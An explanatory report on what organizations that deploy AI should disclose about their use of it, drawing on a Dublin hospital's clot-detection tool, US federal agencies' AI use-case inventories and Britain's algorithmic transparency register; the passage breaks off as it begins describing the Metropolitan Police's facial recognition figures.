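# What organizations that deploy AI should report about their use of it

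## Deployers and the facts only they hold

In deployer reporting, organizations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work disclose what they use it for and how that use turns out. A *developer* (called a "provider" in European law) builds an AI model or system and supplies it. A *deployer* uses the system, for example to screen benefit claims, remove posts from a platform or rank job applicants. One company can be both. Most AI transparency rules address developers and cover training data, testing and safety practices. Deployers have other information, much of which they never share outside the organization.

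### A hospital and the tool it bought

In February 2023 the radiology department of the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin began using a commercial tool from Aidoc that looks for blood clots in the lungs on CT scans. The tool was meant partly to catch clots on scans ordered for other reasons, where a busy radiologist easily overlooks them. When it flags a scan, a trainee radiologist sees an alert on screen and decides whether the alert is right.

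Aidoc knew how its algorithm worked and how it had scored in validation studies, while the hospital knew which patients were scanned, what the radiologists concluded and what treatment followed. In *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, O'Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues (2026) reviewed the hospital's records for the last four months of 2023. Of the 5,523 scans that the tool should have checked for unsuspected clots, 1,179 (21.3%) were never analyzed. About half of these were scans of the coronary arteries or of the aortic arch and neck arteries, most of which never reached the algorithm because of a local fault in routing and selecting images.

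On the scans it checked, the tool flagged 21 of the 32 clots in the radiologists' reports, a sensitivity (the share of real cases found) of 65.6%. Three more clots were on scans it never analysed, so across the hospital it flagged 21 of 35, or 60%. Aidoc could not have calculated either figure from its own test results, because the first requires the radiologists' reports and the second also requires a list of the scans that should have been sent to the tool. The routing fault ended near the close of the period, after the hospital and the vendor corresponded about it.

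A London hospital trust had meanwhile tried Aidoc's software for the same task and got a much better result. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, reported a sensitivity of 96.4% on 5,042 scans, with 0.67% rejected for unknown reasons. The gap between 96% and 60% does not measure how much performance drops in real-world use, because the two studies handled missed clots differently. The London figure assumes that some 4,800 scans nobody re-read contained no missed clots, although the reviewers found three among the 106 unflagged scans they did check. The Dublin team took the radiologists' reports as the truth, so a clot that both the radiologist and the software missed was not counted. The coverage figures are more instructive. London ran its trial offline, before deciding whether to buy, and sent the scans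 straight to the software, so the trial could not reveal a fault in a hospital's everyday routing.

### Tasks, volumes, overrides and incidents

Nearly every reporting scheme covers four kinds of fact about deployment. *Tasks* are the jobs an organization gives the system. *Volume* is how much it uses the system in a given period, measured in scans, decisions, miles or people affected. An *override* occurs when someone in the organization rejects or changes the system's output before it takes effect. An *incident* is an event in which the use of AI directly or indirectly led to harm. An event that could have led to harm but did not is a *near miss*.

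All of these are harder to count than they sound. The Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, builds many of its own radiology tools, and *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how it monitors 17 of them, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. That total overstates real use, because the software processes many scans automatically whether or not anyone looks at the result. For four of the tools, radiologists can click "accept", "rework" or "reject", but they can also read a result without clicking anything, so the clicks understate use. The run count was still useful. When it dropped to zero for two tools, staff discovered that a renamed scan series had cut off one and a change in technical architecture had cut off the other. Dublin had the same sort of problem, which lasted for most of the four months.

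Cook and colleagues could also calculate an override rate from the clicks, but they do not publish one. A low rate may mean that the tool is usually right, or that people have stopped checking it.

The first problem with reporting incidents is that definitions of them differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions and finds that those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the EU's AI Act cover harm that has happened, while the public AI Incident Database also includes near misses. If the Dublin tool missed a clot and a radiologist caught it in time, the event might count under the database's definition but not under the other two. Organizations also cannot leave detection to software. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of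 incidents.

### Why a count needs a denominator

Suppose one hospital reports 10 missed clots in a year and another reports 20. If the first hospital's tool analysed 2,000 scans and the second's analysed 8,000, the second has half the error rate, 2.5 per thousand scans against 5. The number of scans is the *denominator*, the amount of use by which one divides a count of errors or incidents to get a rate. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw incident count depends on at least three things: how much people use the system, how often a use does harm, and how readily anyone notices and reports the harm. The count can double because any one of these doubled.

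The choice of denominator also matters. The Dublin tool's six false alarms made up 0.14% of the scans it analysed, which sounds negligible, but 22% of its alerts, which is the rate the trainee answering them experiences. A report that gave only one of these percentages would mislead some readers.

Outsiders usually lack the usage totals needed to calculate a rate of harm, and their counts of harmful incidents are unreliable too. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The increase came largely from a few entries that each summarize many cases, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its own users. The recorded total therefore depended on what a company with access to the logs chose to publish.

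Researchers rely on substitutes for deployers' own usage data. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the number of deepfake incidents by a measure built from GitHub stars, the bookmarks that programmers give to software projects they like. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, combines user numbers, computing volume and spending into a usage index and concludes that usage is rising substantially faster than incidents. It may well be right that usage is rising faster, but its incident index counts near misses along with actual harm and its usage index relies on consumer products, so neither is much help to someone asking about hospitals.

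### Who would read the reports

A report could have four kinds of reader, each with a different use for it. The developer can fix the product, or help a customer fix the installation, as happened in Dublin. A regulator can compare many deployers and notice that a fault that looks like bad luck at one is occurring at many others. The public, in practice journalists, researchers and campaigners, can check an organization's claims about its AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that such people are often the first to identify harms from technology. The people affected can learn that AI played a part in their case, which they need to know before they can ask for a human to review it.

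One document is unlikely to serve every audience. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, favoured several levels of detail for different audiences, with sensitive material going only to trusted recipients. Radiology already has a reporting arrangement meant for both hospitals and AI developers. Hospitals send the outputs of their AI tools to Assess-AI, a registry run by the American College of Radiology. The registry compares these outputs with findings extracted from the radiologists' reports and shows each hospital its results beside national benchmarks. The college expects developers to use the data to improve later versions of their tools.

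### The case for asking deployers

The argument for deployer reporting starts from the well-supported claim that harm depends on the setting in which AI is used. According to *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis of tools that detect bleeding in the brain, about 40–50% of alerts are false among unselected emergency patients, few of whom have a bleed. With the same software, an alert is much more likely to be right among high-risk patients, more than a third of whom have a bleed. At the Mayo Clinic, new scanners produced images so large that a tool for outlining arteries kept failing, and the median time to finish a case without its help was 44 minutes instead of 19. More generally, tests before release mostly take place in controlled environments that cannot account for real-world conditions, according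 to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST.

The next premise, that developers cannot see most settings, is somewhat overstated. Pratt and Tanjaya report in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* that companies building general-purpose models may lack data from deployment, while the firms that build applications on them have the data but hesitate to share it for reasons of privacy and competition. Yet a developer that serves its model over the internet receives every request and can study them. Anthropic's Economic Index, which Bommasani and colleagues cite, shows that use of its Claude models is concentrated in software development and technical writing. But the developer sees almost nothing of what happens afterwards, such as whether a clerk followed the model's advice or a claimant lost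 a benefit. When people download a model and run it themselves, its developer does not see the requests either.

There is evidence that those who could act on these facts lack them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that use and impact after release were among the most opaque topics. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the researchers had also changed the indicators and added companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that outside researchers cannot get the operational data on AI that companies hold. These findings concern developers more than deployers such as hospitals and employers, for which there is less evidence. The law has begun to require deployers to share some of what they know.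 Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents first to the provider and then to the authorities (*The Law of Stop*, 2026).

Deployers often could collect the facts about their AI use but have not done so, although advocates of reporting tend to assume, without saying so, that they have. In an interview study, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, ten participants were not monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still in early validation. The Dublin hospital had all the necessary records in 2023, but the full coverage figure came from a retrospective study published in 2026. Many organizations would have to compile their figures before they could report them. They would also be assessing their own systems. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) note that an operator typically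 has the most complete data on a system and may also have an interest in the result. They ask for open definitions and, where feasible, independent replication, but do not conclude that the operator's figures are worthless.

### Objections

Collecting these figures costs money. The London team had only 200 scans re-read because radiologists were scarce and there was no funding, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes the usual ways of monitoring hospital AI as inconsistent and resource-intensive. Bommasani and colleagues argue, writing about developers, that companies already produce much of the information for internal purposes, and that an incident report costs nothing until there is an incident. This is convincing for volumes, which the system's log already contains, but not for accuracy, because somebody has to establish the right answer case by case.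 That is a reason to ask for volumes widely, but for measured accuracy only where the stakes justify the labour.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection for most deployers than for developers. Bommasani and colleagues suggest publishing what competitors already know and giving sensitive commercial facts to government in confidence. A hospital can report how many scans it ran and how many clots its tool missed without revealing anything about the algorithm. Those figures may embarrass the vendor, but that doesn't make them trade secrets. The objection is stronger when the way a deployer uses AI is itself confidential. For example, a bank that described its fraud filter too exactly would help fraudsters.

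Deployers' reports can add facts that developers' reports would lack. A developer could have reported the Dublin coverage figure only if the hospital had supplied it. Bommasani and colleagues, however, lean towards making incident reports mandatory for developers and voluntary for downstream users, and they warn of reporting fatigue. Pratt and Tanjaya suggest a sensible division of labour, in which deployers collect information on use and developers aggregate and share it. Double counting is still a nuisance. Lin and colleagues note that several reports may describe the same crash in the US data on crashes involving automated driving.

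The last worry is that reporting will scare organizations away from useful AI. After the Dublin hospital introduced its tool, the share of scans on which radiologists reported an unsuspected clot rose from 0.35% to 0.63%. O'Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may also have been looking harder, so the tool may not explain the whole increase. A bare list of the 14 clots that the tool failed to flag would have made the hospital look worse than a neighbour that had no such tool and did not count missed clots. Organizations could report volumes and benefits alongside failures, but that may not be enough to reassure a nervous hospital manager. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, and they suggest legal safe harbours and other incentives for those who report.

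### Developers' internal use, and chatbots nobody approved

A developer that uses its own models is also their deployer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers the most consequential case, in which AI companies use their models to do AI research, generate training data, run evaluations and maintain core infrastructure. The developer can see the setting in which the models are used, but outsiders cannot, and there is no customer to notice when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists a lack of awareness among the reasons internal use is hard to govern.

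California's law SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but Charnock and colleagues find that it does not specify what information about that use to disclose. They propose, among other things, that companies report which kinds of task the models perform, how long the models typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. That proportion helps readers interpret the number of overrides, since experts can reject only the changes they review. Companies would give the public summaries and share the commercially sensitive detail with regulators and trusted third parties.

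Staff who use chatbots without approval create the opposite problem. When a nurse pastes a discharge letter into a public chatbot, the hospital's work now depends on AI, but the hospital has no log of it. The chatbot's developer has the text but may not know which hospital it came from or what the nurse did with the answer. The hospital can still report its policy, say whether it has surveyed its staff, and state that its usage volumes cover only approved systems. It should leave the figure for unapproved use blank rather than enter zero, because, as Mengesha and colleagues warn, readers of incident data too easily mistake missing numbers for an absence of harm.

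## US federal agencies' inventories of AI uses

Most civilian agencies of the US government must publish a list of their AI uses every year. President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, in Executive Order 13960, and Congress wrote the requirement into law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that supervises agencies' budgets and management, decides what the inventories must contain. They count *use cases*, each of which is one AI system used for one purpose in one organization, so a single chatbot can appear several times.

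### Who reports, and when

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets the rules for the latest round. Agencies had to send their lists to OMB by December 22, 2025 and post public versions by January 28, 2026, later than first planned because of a 43-day government shutdown. OMB finished combining the lists into one public file in April. Agencies include AI that they are developing, buying, piloting or using in daily work, as well as AI they have dropped since the previous list, whether their own staff built it or a contractor supplied it. When in doubt about whether to list a system, they should list it.

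The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not file inventories. Other agencies leave out AI inside national security systems. They also leave out basic and applied research, unless it is meant to build a tool for the agency, the AI already influences decisions about individuals, or the agency has agreed to put the AI into operation. They may remove from the public version anything the law lets them keep confidential, but OMB forbids them to withhold an entry merely to avoid embarrassment or to conceal inefficiency or a violation of law.

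OMB lets agencies report 20 common office uses in bulk, including drafting documents, summarizing long reports, writing code, booking travel and unlocking a phone with one's face. The template has columns for whether the agency uses AI for the task, the name of the product, and the estimated number of licenses or users. *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) is a completed template from OSHRC, a small commission that hears workplace-safety cases. The Department of Energy (DOE) posts a separate spreadsheet of estimated license or user numbers.

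These estimates of licenses or users can be very rough. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists 11 of the 20 office uses and no other AI, and gives "1-100" as the number of licenses or users for each. Nine of the 11 rows name Microsoft's Copilot, so the same people may be counted in all nine.

### What the form asks

An agency fills in up to 23 fields for each use it lists individually. The fields cover names and contact details, the stage of development, the problem the AI is meant to solve, its expected benefits, its outputs, the start date, the vendor, the data behind the model, and whether the use involves personal information. In one field, the agency states which demographic variables, if any, the model uses.

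Agencies must answer nine more questions about each fully deployed high-impact use, meaning one with significant effects on people's rights or safety. They must state whether they tested the system before deployment, assessed its impact and obtained an independent review, and they must describe the potential impacts. The other questions cover monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, an appeal process, and consultation with users and the public. Seven of the nine questions are multiple choice, so agencies can answer them without giving any measurements.

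Of the four kinds of fact that a deployer holds, the form covers one well:

| Kind of fact | Uses listed individually | Office uses reported in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Problem, expected benefits, outputs, topic | One of 20 set tasks |
| Volume | No field | Estimated licenses or users |
| Overrides | No field | No field |
| Incidents | No field | No field |

Officers at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security, use an app called Mobile Fortify to check a person's face or fingerprints against government records. The department's inventory of June 12, 2026 lists it as a high-impact tool in operation since May 20, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*. When asked about monitoring, the department said it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results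 from them and no error rate. ICE also stated that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models, which run on systems at its sister agency, Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The entry gives the app's purpose and start date, but not how many people officers have scanned, how many matches proved wrong, or how often an officer disregarded one.

### The 2025 results

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and labeled 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and benefit programs, reported 215 of the 445. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' tabulation of the Office of Management and Budget's file, lists 114 high-impact uses for the Justice Department and 55 for Homeland Security. The Department of Health and Human Services had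 the longest list, with 447 uses, but labeled only two of them high-impact.

Many of the 3,611 were not in use. AI Analytics counts 1,040 as deployed, 1,479 as pre-deployment, 440 as pilots and 314 as retired, which leaves 338 without a stage. The distinction is easy to miss. For example, the 367 systems "operating" in the headline of *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare, benefits and services* (Oliverio, 2026) are the VA's total across all stages.

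The number of AI uses that agencies reported grew by 69% from 2024 to 2025, measured against the 2,133 uses in OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), which gives the total as of January 23, 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* also puts the increase at nearly 70%. Government Executive reports an increase of 105% because it starts from the list OMB first published in December 2024, which had 1,757 uses by its count and about 1,700 by FedScoop's. The 2025 total is 2.06 times Government Executive's count for that list. The 69% figure is better because the December list was incomplete, as several agencies had struggled to meet the deadline.

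Even that figure is a poor guide to how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that there had been no major change in its strategy or actual use, and that the new list included research and development projects NASA had not reported before. Without NASA, the total rose by 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow who analyzed the inventory, said the overall increase probably came from both better reporting and new uses, as well as from NASA.

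NASA's earlier numbers were no steadier. It was one of the two agencies with the most AI uses in fiscal year 2022, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The Energy Department's list also grew in 2023, which the department attributed to a clarification of what counted as research. The list then shrank in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, to 340.

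Even a complete inventory would not measure how much each tool is used. One entry may be a model that three analysts open once a month, and another a phone line that answers thousands of callers a day. The most heavily used tools may be the ones reported in the least detail. Agencies may report some tasks in bulk, including drafting and summarizing with a chatbot. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the government's major agencies had given at least one big chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Copilot, to at least 10,000 employees.

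### What counts as high-impact

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that governs how agencies use AI, defines a use as high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for an agency decision or action with legal, binding, material or otherwise significant consequences for rights or safety. For these uses, agencies must put minimum safeguards in place or stop using the tool, unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memo lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who gets benefits and screening job applicants. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

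In the 2025 inventory, agencies listed 110 uses as presumed high-impact but found not to be, so they did not have to answer the nine extra questions about them. Homeland Security used this category heavily. In January 2026 the department listed 46 active uses in it and labeled 51 others high-impact, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, it reasoned that the AI supports a decision without being the principal basis for it.

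This reasoning is hard to accept for at least one of them, ELITE, a Palantir tool that uses generative AI to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants for ICE's deportation officers. Homeland Security says that the tool produces only address data, which officers check before they decide what to do. If the officers have already chosen whom to look for, the address is not the basis of that choice, but it may well be the main reason they go to a particular house. If the address is wrong and the officers check it hurriedly, they will knock on a stranger's door because of the tool's output.

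Wirtschafter calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. A definition based on the second test would cover many more tools, some of them little more than search engines. That would be a significant burden if each tool then needed an impact assessment, but a small one if the agency only had to answer a few more questions in the inventory.

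The Biden administration had asked whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, and the new wording seems to have changed the results only slightly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried the old risk labels, 175 became high-impact and 32 did not, including nine that the Justice Department uses in law enforcement. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses without the old labels became high-impact. The share of all entries with a risk label fell from 16.5% to 12.3%, partly because of NASA's research projects. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

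In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, 2026). Yet OMB lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, and under its memo a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". OPM replies that oversight alone does not exempt a tool, but that an independent review gives the decision a justification of its own. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, objects that a tool that assesses candidates and recommends some of them will obviously have a large influence on who gets the job.

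OPM's position is reasonable if the officials study each file and often depart from the AI's recommendation, but if they approve nearly everything in a few seconds, the AI is making the decisions. The rate at which officials override the AI would be useful evidence, although a low rate has more than one possible explanation. Agencies are not asked to report this rate in the inventory, so an agency can exempt a tool because of a review that outsiders cannot check.

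Agencies may not have enough people for careful review. At a conference in October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" and said "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas was talking about AI agents with minimal privileges on well-monitored networks, and did not mention decisions about loans or benefits. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at CBP, spoke in favor of human review at the same event. But if reviewers are as scarce elsewhere in government as Rojas suggests, an agency that relies on human review to avoid the high-impact label should have to show that the review takes place.

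### Homeland Security revises its list

Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to apply the minimum safeguards to their high-impact uses of AI or end those uses. Homeland Security had much left to do. In January, officers already had Mobile Fortify, but ICE had not completed an impact assessment or set up monitoring, a fail-safe or an appeal process for it. When the department posted its revised inventory in July, it had filled in most of the answers about safeguards. Anex-Ries asked what had happened with these tools between April and July.

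Some entries had become less informative, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). CBP had classified Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, an identity tool for travelers, as high-impact. It reclassified the tool as presumed high-impact but found not to be, gave no reason, and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. "CBP had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it," said Tom Bowman, policy counsel at CDT. The department did explain why it downgraded a tool that uses facial recognition to detect fraud in visa applications, describing it as an advanced search function. OMB's memo calls for a public summary of every such determination, with its justification, but OMB's 2025 guidance set a publication deadline only for waivers.

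ICE changed the status of its license plate reader from deployed back to pilot, although the department had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration and meet a few other conditions. ICE removed the safeguard answers for this tool too. All of them had been "in-progress".

Other corrections revealed that tools listed as pre-deployment or pilots were already in operation. ICE listed its real-time translation service as pre-deployment in January, then as deployed since June 2025 in its July update. Officers had therefore been using a high-impact tool in immigration interviews for about a year before the public inventory showed it as deployed. The Coast Guard had similarly listed a tool for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.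 If other agencies make the same mistake, the government has more than 1,040 AI uses in operation.

The department also retired four uses. The best known is ICE's "Hurricane Score", which dated from February 2019. It rated from one to five how likely people were to abscond when ICE was monitoring them in the community instead of detaining them. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) points out that one of the score's inputs was how closely ICE was already monitoring the person. Closer supervision could therefore raise a person's score, which could then justify even closer supervision.

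The department did not explain the retirement. Wirtschafter guessed that the tool had not helped ICE as ICE intended. Seven years of records could have shown whether this was true, since ICE knew whom it had scored and who later absconded, but the inventory has no field for such results. After an agency retires a use, OMB requires the agency to list it only once more.

Another of the four was an AI tool that ICE had used since January 2026 to score job applicants' resumes. ICE had labeled it high-impact. The following month, OPM advised agencies that tools for evaluating applicants generally don't need that label.

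### What auditors and records requests found

In its 2023 report, GAO examined the early inventories of 20 agencies and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Some left out required facts such as the stage of development, and two included tools that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. In 2024 it checked the 2023 inventories of Homeland Security and the VA, and both still had gaps.

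The safeguard answers in the 2025 inventory are also incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics counts 16 high-impact uses with an established appeal process and 317 with no answer, but its figures include pilots and planned tools, for which agencies did not yet have to answer. Friedler noted that the VA, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, published less about its safeguards for 2025 than it had for 2024. Some agencies omit the identification numbers that let readers follow an entry from year to year, so Brookings had to match uses by agency and name.

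In February 2026, GAO found that Homeland Security's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. In that inventory, ICE reported that Mobile Fortify's safeguards were unfinished. Because "in progress" is an allowed answer, a department can complete its inventory before it finishes the safeguards.

Finding tools that an agency left off its public inventory requires its internal records, because checks on whether the form is filled in properly cover only the tools listed. Three advocacy groups sued for such records under the Freedom of Information Act. Mackler reports that the records show ICE operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory showed 23. Omitting the other 19 or so did not necessarily break the rules, because they exempt some research and sensitive systems and a yearly list is soon out of date. But Homeland Security's inspector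 general separately found 66 uses on the department's internal inventory that the department had kept out of public reporting without formal justification. The gap may have closed at CBP, where the records from the lawsuit show 62 active systems and the public page now lists roughly 60.

The Small Business Administration published its first inventory in March 2026, two months after the deadline. Its inspector general then found that the inventory omitted a pilot program to detect fraud in pandemic relief loans, as FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. Readers of the public inventory could not have questioned the managers' view, because the pilot was not listed.

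### What the inventory has achieved

Much of the criticism above relies on facts that the agencies themselves published. The FBI disclosed its use of Amazon's Rekognition, a facial recognition product, in the 2023 inventory, but the Justice Department's list a year later did not include it. Palantir had long been a known supplier to Homeland Security, but its products first appeared in the department's AI inventory in January 2026. The news site 404 Media had already exposed Mobile Fortify, and the inventory confirmed that both ICE and CBP used it and gave a start date.

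Agencies also name their vendors, so outsiders can see how much the government depends on particular companies. Government Executive counted 102 uses that run on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that involve Anthropic's Claude. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, the inventory was a first list of the work affected.

Some entries have improved. Bowman called the revised entry for ICE's translation service "what a good disclosure looks like" because it names the vendor, the risks and the steps ICE takes to reduce them. In the same revision, the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact and described its safeguards, but said an appeal process was not applicable. The Environmental Protection Agency first posted its list late, on February 10, 2026, but EPA's *Artificial Intelligence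 Use Case Inventory* (2026) gives the dates of later versions, so readers can at least tell that the list has changed. Coverage also grew from 21 agencies in 2023 to 41 in 2025, by Brookings' count.

The inventory is most useful for finding out that a tool exists and whom to ask about it, but it helps little in judging whether the tool works. This information is especially valuable in immigration and policing, where the people affected may never learn that AI played a part in their case.

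### The 2026 inventory

OMB appears not to have published guidance for the 2026 inventory by early December 2026. Agencies may still have received it, because the 2025 guidance, dated June 27, at first circulated only inside the government. NASA says on its *AI Inventory* page that it has submitted its list to OMB "for 2026", but it may be referring to the 2025 inventory, which agencies published in 2026.

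A field for volume would have a precedent. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) required agencies to submit metrics on AI uses that they did not list individually, and the 2025 form for office tools has a column for the number of licenses or users. An agency that can estimate how many of its employees have AI office tools could also estimate how many people its high-impact tools assessed in a year.

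## Britain's register of algorithmic tools and London police counts of facial recognition

The US inventory has no field for how often an agency uses each individually listed tool. Britain's register of algorithmic tools includes a question about scale, which public bodies answer in prose. The register is compulsory only for central government, so police forces can choose whether to file a record. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes a row of numbers for each time it scans faces in the street.

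### Which tools belong on the register

In November 2021, the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), which consists of a template for describing algorithmic tools and a public website for the completed records. The year before, an algorithm that estimated exam grades during the pandemic turned out to favor pupils at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI site, argues that secrecy worsened that controversy and others like it.

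The UK government made the standard mandatory in February 2024, and its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out who must comply. It covers all departments and any agencies that serve the public or routinely deal with it, such as the prison service and the Land Registry. Bodies that rarely deal with the public are exempt. Sixteen ministries and the tax authority had to comply first.

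A tool needs a record if it interacts directly with the public or has "significant influence" on a decision that affects them. Assisting a decision counts as significant influence, so a score that only helps staff sort cases can qualify. This test is much wider than the American one, which requires AI to be a principal basis for the decision. ELITE, the tool that finds addresses for US deportation officers, would probably meet the British test, although an exemption might keep the details out of the record.

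The same software may need a record for one use but not for another. A department needs no record if it uses text recognition to digitize an archive, but it does if it uses it on paper application forms, because the software could have trouble reading some people's handwriting and hurt their chances. Civil servants can use Microsoft's Copilot to summarize meetings without creating a record of the tool, but a tool that summarizes the public's replies to a consultation requires one. A caseworker's use of Copilot to summarize one applicant's letters falls somewhere between those two examples.

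The duty to report begins when a tool reaches the pilot stage. When a department retires a tool, it must mark the published record as retired. US agencies list a use only once more after retiring it, so retired tools should be easier to look up in the British register.

Officials decide what to leave out by imagining that someone has requested the full record under the Freedom of Information Act, and they withhold whatever they could lawfully refuse to release. They usually give a vaguer answer or write "EXEMPT" with a reason. If the government would refuse even to confirm that the tool exists, it publishes nothing. Under the policy, officials should not cite commercial secrecy too freely, and companies that sell tools for decisions about the public should accept this much openness.

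### Slow growth and an evaluation without published findings

The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard template* has two tiers, a short summary and a more detailed account. It covers how much the organization uses the tool, how people review its output, and how someone affected can appeal. But a department can complete the template by describing the reviewer's job without reporting how often reviewers disagree with the tool, and by describing the appeal route without reporting how many people appealed or won. Even a precise usage figure soon goes out of date unless someone updates the record.

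Departments were slow to publish. In May 2025, fifteen months after the standard became mandatory, the register had just over 70 records, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. By April 2026 it had 125. The gap between that total and the US government's 3,611 entries is weak evidence that Britain uses less AI, because the British register leaves out most internal office tools and anything not yet in a pilot.

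The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the register, reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified. GDS overstates the coverage when it says this gives "a full picture" of algorithms in central government services, because the commitment covered only tools identified as of March 2025 and excluded the departments' associated public bodies, which handle much of the contact with citizens. GDS began a campaign to help those bodies find and record their tools only in July 2025.

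In March 2026 GDS completed an evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding and trust. GDS says on its progress page that the work "provided insights" for future reporting, but doesn't say what they were. It describes the evaluation as an analysis of published records, which can show whether the records are clear and complete. GDS would have to ask readers to find out whether the records change their trust.

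Earlier research for the government gave little reason to expect a large effect. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, members of the public wanted as much information as possible made available, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. The researchers thought a transparency standard might raise public understanding and trust only slightly, because few people take much interest in the subject. If so, a better test of the register than average public trust would be whether a journalist, a claimant's lawyer or a member of parliament has used a record to find a problem. Numbers would help them do that.

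### The Met's deployment table

In live facial recognition (LFR), cameras film people walking past and software compares each face with a watchlist of photographs. According to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), the software converts a face into a set of numbers and scores its similarity to every face on the list. If a score exceeds a threshold, a nearby officer receives an alert, looks at the match and decides whether to approach the person. Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly, wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the technology.

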